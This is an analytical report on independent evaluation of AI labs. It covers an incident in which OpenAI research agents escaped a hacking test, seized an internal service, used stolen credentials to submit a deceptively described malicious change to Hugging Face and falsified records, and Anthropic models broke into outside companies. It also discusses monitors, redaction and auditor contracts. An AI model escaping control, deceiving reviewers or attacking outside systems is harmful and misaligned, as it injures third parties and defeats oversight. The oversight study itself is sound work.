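OpenAI's own report also contains the facts most embarrassing to the company. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, the day before agents got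 out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings. METR's seven questions concerned the agents' conduct, so anyone who read only the outsiders' report would have learned much less about OpenAI's conduct.

This counts in favour of OpenAI's openness, but it also means that nobody outside the company has confirmed the account of the warnings. OpenAI says it worked with external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding, but its technical report describes CrowdStrike as an expert retained to assist the company's lawyers. An adviser in that position may be honest but has no duty to inform the public.

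### What the investigators could not check

The internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. There was a good safety reason for this, but it meant that nobody could test the explanations for the attack by experiment. Transcripts show what the agents wrote when they decided to join, but only an experiment could establish which circumstances led them to join. An investigator with access to the model could have run the same tasks with the impossible ones removed, or with clearer instructions, to see whether the agents still attacked.

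Outsiders also had no way to check OpenAI's claims about its remedies. For instance, OpenAI reports that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI built this system after the incident, when it knew what to look for. A better test would be whether the system catches a kind of misbehaviour its designers haven't seen.

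Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol's analyses often took the viewpoint of the agent being analysed. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given it a harmless description. The analysing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

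The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but acknowledge that they might have missed it. A model from another company would have been a useful check because it would be less likely to share Sol's biases.

Even with this help, the evaluators ran out of time. They had AI agents search all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour. According to Redwood Research's version of the report, they did not have time to read and use much of the resulting analysis for three of these, including sophisticated evasion of security checks. More days or more people would have fixed this without OpenAI revealing anything further.

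### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI sent feedback or redactions four times between 2 and 24 August. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, citing intellectual property. Like the *Frontier Risk Report*, the report opens with a statement that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

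Critics replied that a report its subject can edit isn't independent, and that the investigators need OpenAI's goodwill to be invited again. METR concedes part of this. It writes that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

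The published text gives some reason to believe it. The report contradicts OpenAI on the agents' motive and on the falsified records, and it describes the limits of its own evidence at length. An evaluator who mainly wanted to please the company would have avoided both. The scope is the more serious weakness. OpenAI agreed to questions about what its agents had done but excluded questions about its own decisions, so even fully candid answers would leave those decisions unexamined.

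### Tests that broke into real companies

Evidence against handing tests to outsiders emerged the same summer. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google that were meant to attack imitation targets in a closed environment reached real companies during misconfigured tests. The security company Irregular ran some of these tests.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, report that Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. The models stole data from one company and planted malware in another. Nobody noticed until months later, when an announcement by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to go through its old records.

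According to this account, the contractor made the original mistake. But the model was Anthropic's, and Anthropic could have found the break-ins sooner by examining records it already had. When a lab and a contractor share a test, each may assume that the other is watching. A contract could prevent this by stating who checks that the environment is closed before each run and who reads the logs afterwards.

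The episode is a reason to set minimum security standards for anyone who tests hacking ability. It is weaker evidence for keeping such tests inside the labs, because OpenAI ran ExploitGym on its own computers and its agents still escaped. The in-house case was worse in one respect, because OpenAI's staff had seen several warnings and let the tests continue.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had responded by halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. That was a sensible precaution, but while it lasted, outsiders could not check the abilities that had caused the harm.

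Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them, and they want licensed outside organisations to verify the labs' safety. Freedman has an interest in this conclusion because he runs Fathom, which campaigns for such verification. The argument fits Anthropic's case well, because neither the victims nor anyone else had noticed. It fits OpenAI's less well, because Hugging Face had announced its breach before OpenAI knew the cause. Hugging Face's own investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so it might have identified the attacker without OpenAI's help.

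### Missed faults and unpublished findings

Reports like these describe what evaluators found. Working out how often they miss things would require knowing the total number of faults, which nobody does. There is a way to estimate it if two teams examine the same model separately. If one finds a faults, the other finds b, and m of these are the same, the total is roughly:

N ≈ a × b / m

Suppose one team finds 10 faults and the other finds 8, with 4 in common. The estimated total is 20. Together they have found 14, so about 6 remain. If some faults are easy to find and both teams find those first, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of missed faults will be too low.

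None of the cases above allows this calculation. METR and Transluce both tested o3 before its release, but they looked for different things. OpenAI and the Hugging Face investigators examined the same incident, but OpenAI chose most of the data and read the outsiders' drafts, so their findings were not independent. A lab could make the calculation possible by giving two evaluators the same model and question and asking each to submit its list before seeing the other's.

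Unpublished work is harder to estimate. METR's private reports contain more than the public versions, and its redaction statements give readers some idea of how much the difference matters, but those statements exist only for published reports. If a lab refused permission to publish, or ended a test early and never invited the evaluator back, the public would probably see nothing, and the published cases would make outside evaluation look more open than it is.

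## The contracts of evaluators embedded in the labs since September 2026

OpenAI agreed the terms of the Hugging Face investigation only after its agents had done the damage, and then extended them twice. An evaluator already embedded in the company could have started sooner. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed evaluators. The agreements that followed differ widely in what evaluators may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish.

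### The pledges and the five conditions

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, announced the same day that his company would follow Anthropic (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). He promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI added a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

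A company can interpret these phrases narrowly. A new employee on one project sees much less than a senior risk researcher, and evaluators can control every word of a report and still have to leave out their evidence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter of 18 September, is more precise. Its signatories, who numbered more than 200 by October, set five conditions:

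- Evaluators are independent of AI companies in ownership, business and pay. They keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can talk freely to the company's board. The company may remove information only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
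- The company does not retaliate over an unflattering result, and evaluators have funding that would survive one.
- Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to data that belongs to customers and other third parties. They can also talk to relevant staff one to one.

The signatories cite AEF-1, the Forum's standard of minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, as an example of how to write such terms down. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio were among its early adopters. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, which should make those conditions easier to compare with other evaluators'.

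People from all three organisations signed the letter, so some signatories would benefit if the labs accepted it. The conditions still let a company choose its own evaluator, as factories did under the old system in Gujarat.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei and Altman made their pledges before the companies had agreed on contracts. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Proposals under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, one of the people said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

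Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

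These replies leave much of the story unrefuted. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some reports, and OpenAI's right to redact could give it nearly as much control if it also decides what counts as confidential. The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, details of how a company rewards a model during training might explain why the model cheats and also help a competitor build a better one.

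The companies' fear of leaks has some basis, because an organisation that keeps secrets for several labs will be an attractive target. METR disclosed in its list of updates in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Evaluators in its lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. Evaluators in the highest tier have similar publication rights, and their access is close to an employee's. Only the six METR staff are in this tier so far.

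Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories that it fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

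The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (how their networks are built). The letter's fifth condition allows an exception for customer data but does not mention architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries evaluators who also work for other companies could leak architectural details. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Lack of access to the architecture probably matters little for most questions about a model's conduct. It would matter more if a new design hid a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it, because the evaluators might need to understand the design to assess the danger.

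SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards (Reuters). Starting a new partner on a small task is reasonable, but the prospect of these benefits gives SecureBio a reason to please the company it is reviewing. SecureBio also needs permission to publish, so it lacks the full editorial control required by the letter's first condition.

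Anthropic's terms with Accenture are also at an early stage, and Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic make it less independent. Anthropic is in talks with Hugging Face as well.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Depending on the task, the four firms may get checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table compares METR's agreement with Anthropic to the two agreements whose terms are clearest.

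| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors; no customer data, privileged material or architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI can withhold items for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
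| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Team and duration | Six people, in place by 15 October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the team |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
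| Publication | No veto | Two reports; limits on using what staff say | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |
| Disputes | METR can contest redactions publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee |

Apollo will publish one report on what training rewarded and another on testing, internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect a model secretly working against it. Both reports will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

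An unusual term lets Apollo publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo statement that Mowshowitz quotes. If an engineer told Apollo that their team had skipped a test to meet a deadline, Apollo would have to find a record of the decision or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

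This rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee can misremember or pass on a rumour. But the company controls one of the two ways Apollo can publish a claim about the company's conduct, and the other will be harder to use without access to Slack.

Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms of the four contracts. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

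The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction because ordinary users and researchers cannot test those models themselves. If Transluce found that a test works on a released model but fails on an unreleased one, its public report could include only the first result. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company should see both results, but the public would depend on the committee to act.

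METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In this form of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI found that the Hugging Face agents had learned some of their bad habits this way. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run, and set its own priorities within the access agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to another METR assessment of the systems that monitor its AI agents.

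According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. The largest run is a sensible place to look, and METR could still find a great deal there, but it would miss a problem that arose in a smaller run. As OpenAI describes the arrangement, METR has no say in which run it examines.

Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Its work may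 make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much independent evidence about them.

### Critics of OpenAI's terms and the company's replies

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, so OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise in at least one of the four agreements. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because staff can tell evaluators what they are missing (Boise State Public Radio). Mowshowitz writes that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

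Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, so the magazine has a stake in the matter. Different terms may be justified, since a team that studies activations needs different access from one that studies how a company makes decisions. But neither task seems to require an evaluator to avoid unapproved colleagues.

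Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI chose capable evaluators and let them in voluntarily, but he thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which it plausibly meets, and did not mention the pledge. He worries that the company is quietly replacing a strong promise with a weaker one.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

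Standards are indeed unsettled, since AEF-1 has only a few adopters and the Forum's letter is not binding. But Anthropic had no settled standard either when it gave METR broader access a month earlier, so a better defence of OpenAI's limits is that its agreements are pilots. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, although they have not finalised the details. If that assessment has the same limits, they will be much harder to explain as caution in a first attempt.

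OpenAI does better on the second condition. It has brought in four organisations with different methods, while Anthropic has given its highest level of access to only one. But OpenAI's assessors mostly have different tasks, so readers may have few chances to compare two teams' answers to the same question. Apollo and METR come closest to overlapping, because both will look at what training has taught OpenAI's models.

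### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, while still negotiating these contracts, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigators during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on that incident.

Balesni and Korbak both say that managers linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies. Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing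 of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real cause was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. They also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in public, but gave no details, citing the privacy of employment matters. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, the researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

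Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider decide between them. An employee may have leaked something the company had good reason to protect, and a company may also use a minor breach as an excuse to remove a critic. In an open letter, the three said they worried that their former colleagues would now be afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, and Balesni and Korbak worried that it would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed with METR five weeks later, although it agreed to less than METR had proposed.

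The dismissals could weaken an audit whoever is right. An employee considering telling an evaluator about a problem now knows that misjudging what is confidential could end their career. The Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators but not the staff who talk to them. A list of approved contacts might help, since the people on it have clear permission to talk. But an employee who is not on the list probably cannot approach Apollo in confidence, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. METR's own proposal of 14 October included private interviews with staff, which would address this problem more directly.

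### What redaction can remove

A METR report on Anthropic from 5 November is an early indication of how much a company may redact under such terms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work was separate from the embedded programme and had begun well before it (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). But it gave METR a similar kind of access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined data on training and computing power, saw test results for unreleased models and interviewed staff.

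METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI to develop new models, but considered that figure very uncertain. If both estimates are right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

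Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7 times. In the report, METR found 1.9 times on the same kind of measure, because its inside access let it include models that Anthropic had not released. The margins of error are wide, so the reason for the difference matters more than its size. Under a rule like the one in Transluce's contract, METR could not have published results from those models.

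Inside access also helped METR discount weak evidence. In informal Slack polls, some of Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the data seems to have changed their minds.

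However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, including its analysis of bottlenecks, or obstacles that might slow progress. METR had seen no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its understanding had changed several times during the assessment. Readers cannot judge whether its final view was better supported than its earlier ones. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

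McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. That argument is plausible, but it also suits a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each motive contributed.

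The redactions could comply with the Forum's conditions, which allow a company to protect critical intellectual property and public safety. A company could therefore meet the third condition and still leave the public unable to check an evaluator's main conclusion. A second evaluator could read the unredacted report under the same secrecy rules and publish only whether the evidence supports that conclusion.

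METR's statements about redaction are at least informative, because METR doesn't give the same reassurance every time. Its Hugging Face report opened with a reassurance, but this time METR warned readers that important evidence was missing.

### Whether six people can cover a company

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes METR's access to Anthropic but argues that such a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with training records, incident reports and test results, and that some of them would go unread. John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, called the arrangement exactly the type of oversight that people had been asking for.

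A rough calculation supports Krell. Apollo's six people will work at OpenAI for four months, which gives them about 500 working days in total. The Hugging Face investigators spent a combined 18 working days on site on one incident and still ran out of time. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, has described that incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. At 18 days each, Apollo's team could examine about 28 of them if it did nothing else. Most were probably simpler than the Hugging Face break-in, but the team also has to examine training data and monitoring systems.

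However, a small team doesn't have to read every transcript if it can choose them at random. If it reads 1,000 and finds no sign of sabotage, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all the transcripts contain sabotage that a reader would recognise, however large the company is. Reading 20 transcripts a day would take 50 of the 500 working days, although the Hugging Face transcripts were often too long for anyone to read at that speed.

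Random samples are much less useful for rare events. If a company's agents complete a million tasks, a sabotage rate just below 3 in 1,000 would mean nearly 3,000 cases. Someone outside the company also needs to choose the sample, whereas OpenAI chose it at the start of the Hugging Face investigation. METR's permission to sample records from OpenAI's largest training run could therefore be more useful than a longer list of documents selected by OpenAI.

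Evaluators can also use AI to read more, but Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (Mother Jones). A team of six that has to check such results may not get through much more than it would without AI. For now, a team of this size can investigate a few specific claims well, but it cannot credibly say that it has audited the whole company.

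### What embedding costs in independence

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Krell points out that the bank teams are larger, rotate their staff and have decades of established practice. The labs also have more power than banks do, because both chose their evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangement, while a bank does not invite its examiners and cannot stop working with them.

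METR is better protected than most evaluators against losing money over a harsh report, because by August it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months (METR). But it still depends on the labs for access, and Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know this access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Transluce will be writing its report on OpenAI while hoping for broader access in 2027, which OpenAI could withhold without clearly breaching the ban on retaliation in the Forum's fourth condition. A company could reduce this pressure by committing to the next assessment before it sees the results of the first.

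Secrecy also keeps other people from checking the embedded evaluators' work. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also excludes colleagues who might notice a mistake or an overly generous judgement. Barring people from working at two labs at once would also make it harder to produce comparisons like those in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, and would leave each lab with fewer evaluators from an already small pool of experts.

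Someone who has read a company's secrets may also find it harder to speak freely about that company afterwards, because they must make sure each statement rests on public information. If the best evaluators all sign such agreements, fewer people will be left to criticise the labs from outside. Transluce says it will continue its public research and incident investigations alongside the embedded work. The Forum's signatories also want embedding to add to other forms of outside access, but both kinds of work draw on the same small group of people.

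## Surveys and counts of who audits and who is able to

Researchers have counted what dozens of developers and outsiders publish about their tests. This gives a broader but shallower picture than an embedded evaluator gets of one company. The counts rely mostly on public documents, so they miss unreported tests.

### What developers and outsiders report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 release reports by model developers to 248 later sources, such as research papers and leaderboards. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources. The researchers scored each source from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about seven kinds of social impact. Writing only "we check for bias" would score 1, a benchmark result without a clear method 2, and a full account of the test 3.

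Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The table shows which topics each group covered. Each third-party result is one model's result in one source, so a paper with results for ten models counts ten times.

| Topic | Developers' release reports that cover it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Hateful or culturally sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
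| Unequal performance between groups | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 8% | 0 |

The gap in detail partly results from how the researchers counted. A release report gets a 0 for every topic it leaves out, and on average these reports leave out two-thirds. A third-party study is in the data only because it examined a topic, so omissions can't lower its score. On the topics they do cover, release reports average about 1.7, based on the published tables, which is much closer to the third-party average of 2.64. The researchers also accepted only peer-reviewed papers from third parties, and reviewers usually insist on a clear method.

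Outsiders can study a model's stereotypes by sending it questions, but they need the company's records to find out what it paid its data labellers or how much electricity it used in training. More outside testing would therefore not fill every gap in the developers' reports.

Developers can also stop reporting what they once did. Their reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, and one said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This suggests a reason for the decline, but ten interviews are too few to establish how common it is.

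The scores measure how fully a source describes a test, so a badly designed test could still score 3. The study also left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute because they deal with other subjects, such as biological weapons. It therefore doesn't show whether outsiders report more fully than labs do on the most dangerous capabilities.

### What companies disclose about outside testing

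*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, including several about testing.

| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of its own risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Names of outside parties it contracted to test for risks | 5 |
| A way for outside researchers to get free use of the model | 5 |
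| Whether it gives anyone special access, and how many users have it | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| How far its training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |

The last row matters because a model may reproduce memorised answers if the questions were in its training data, and outsiders who can't inspect that data have trouble ruling this out. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which contains the index's scores for OpenAI's o3, gives the company no point for outside access to training data because OpenAI named no financially independent organisation that had such access. In its November 2026 agreements, OpenAI promised some assessors selected training data, so its practice has changed since the report.

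Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and AI21 Labs named the outside parties they had hired to test for risks. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that did not. A company can earn this point by naming any contractor, even one that depends on its business, and can lose it by letting outsiders test its models without naming them. The index therefore measures openness about outside testing, not how much testing took place or how independent it was.

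The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the method changed. The researchers replaced or rewrote most of the questions, 55 of which were new, and made some of them stricter. They also compiled the reports for six companies that did not submit their own. However, some companies also stopped disclosing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power it used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

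Scores also depend on companies' effort. The average rose by nearly 10 points after companies saw their first scores and responded with corrections or new disclosures. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and was the only company whose risk tests outsiders could repeat. So a company can disclose this much, but IBM's model was small and cost about $10 million. The leading labs have more commercial secrets to protect, and repeatable risk tests would be most valuable for their models.

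### Four questions about who controls an evaluation

Someone can take part in an evaluation without having much say in it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, ask four questions about the people who do the work:

- **Power:** who decides what to test and how to score it, and who controls the computers, data, funds and access to models?
- **Access:** on what terms can the evaluators use these resources, and for how long?
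- **Adequacy:** is the test rigorous, and does it suit the place where people will use the system?
- **Independence:** can the evaluators choose what to test, run it, publish the results and carry on without anyone else's approval?

They applied the questions to 12 evaluation projects in Africa from 2022 to 2025, which they selected from more than 200 sources. Three researchers independently coded each project using public documents, then settled their disagreements.

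| Who controlled the design and the resources | Projects | Independence of the African evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Others controlled the resources and most or all of the design | Two international joint tests that included Kenya | None in one, minimal in the other |
| Others controlled both, and no African author had a design or analysis role | A study of herbal medicine questions; a study of fetal ultrasound scans | Not assessed |
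| African teams controlled the design, and others the resources | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, which test models in African languages | Partial |
| African teams controlled the design but ran no models | A critique of a medical benchmark; a review of AI in universities | Independent only as written analysis |
| African team controlled the design and some of the resources | Lelapa AI's language model InkubaLM | Partial |
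| African teams controlled both | Sunbird AI's speech recognition study; SAfriSenti, a study of sentiment in tweets | High |

Uhura shows that auditors need more than the ability to design a test. African researchers translated questions into six languages and used them to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the paper's co-authors. The researchers could publish their findings, but they could see only the models' outputs, and either company could have ended their access.

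In the ultrasound study, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans from 120 patients, and researchers in Barcelona did the training and analysis. Adan and colleagues attribute this division of work to expertise, institutional capacity and who had the authority to run the evaluation. A shortage of powerful computers doesn't explain it, because the researchers needed only one ordinary graphics card.

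Their main finding is that teams that controlled the design but not the resources never had more than partial independence. They acknowledge that part of the link between resources and independence follows from their definitions, but their coding rules nearly guarantee this result. They define "partial" as controlling the design and publication while relying on resources that someone can withdraw, and "high" as also controlling how the tests run, so a team that relied on a company's credits could hardly have been coded as "high".

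The study is more useful for showing how often evaluators lack control, and over what. Only two of the 12 projects reached high independence, both with modest resources. Sunbird used about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips, and the SAfriSenti team relied on university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. But Sunbird tested speech recognition models it had trained itself, and SAfriSenti adapted existing models, so neither had to ask a frontier lab for access. None of the 12 projects documents access to a model before its release or to the internals of a closed model.

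The rules for judging who controls resources are also debatable. A charitable grant counts as the evaluator's own resource because the funder can't take it back at will during the grant period, while credits from a company don't count. That distinction makes sense for a single study, but over several years a foundation can decline to renew a grant, much as a company can decline to renew credits. The foundation does have less reason to object to a finding about a company's model.

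### Ten government institutes and three joint tests

To check whether the pattern was specific to poorer countries, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests that the international network of government institutes ran between November 2024 and July 2025. The table shows the number of tests in which public reports record each role. "Designed" includes contributing new tasks or measures as well as leading.

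| Institute | Took part | Ran models | Designed | Led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second test, Kenya's staff assessed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, which tested AI agents, they also wrote ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Of the four institutes that helped design the third test without leading it, only Kenya's had no record of running a model.

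There is no record of Canada, a rich country, running a model either, so national income can't fully explain the division. Canada and Kenya may have agreed to specialise in language work, or the reports may have left out some of their work. The second test included open-weight models, so participants could run their own copies without a developer's permission. Sharing computing power and training would therefore probably have been enough to let more institutes repeat that part of the work.

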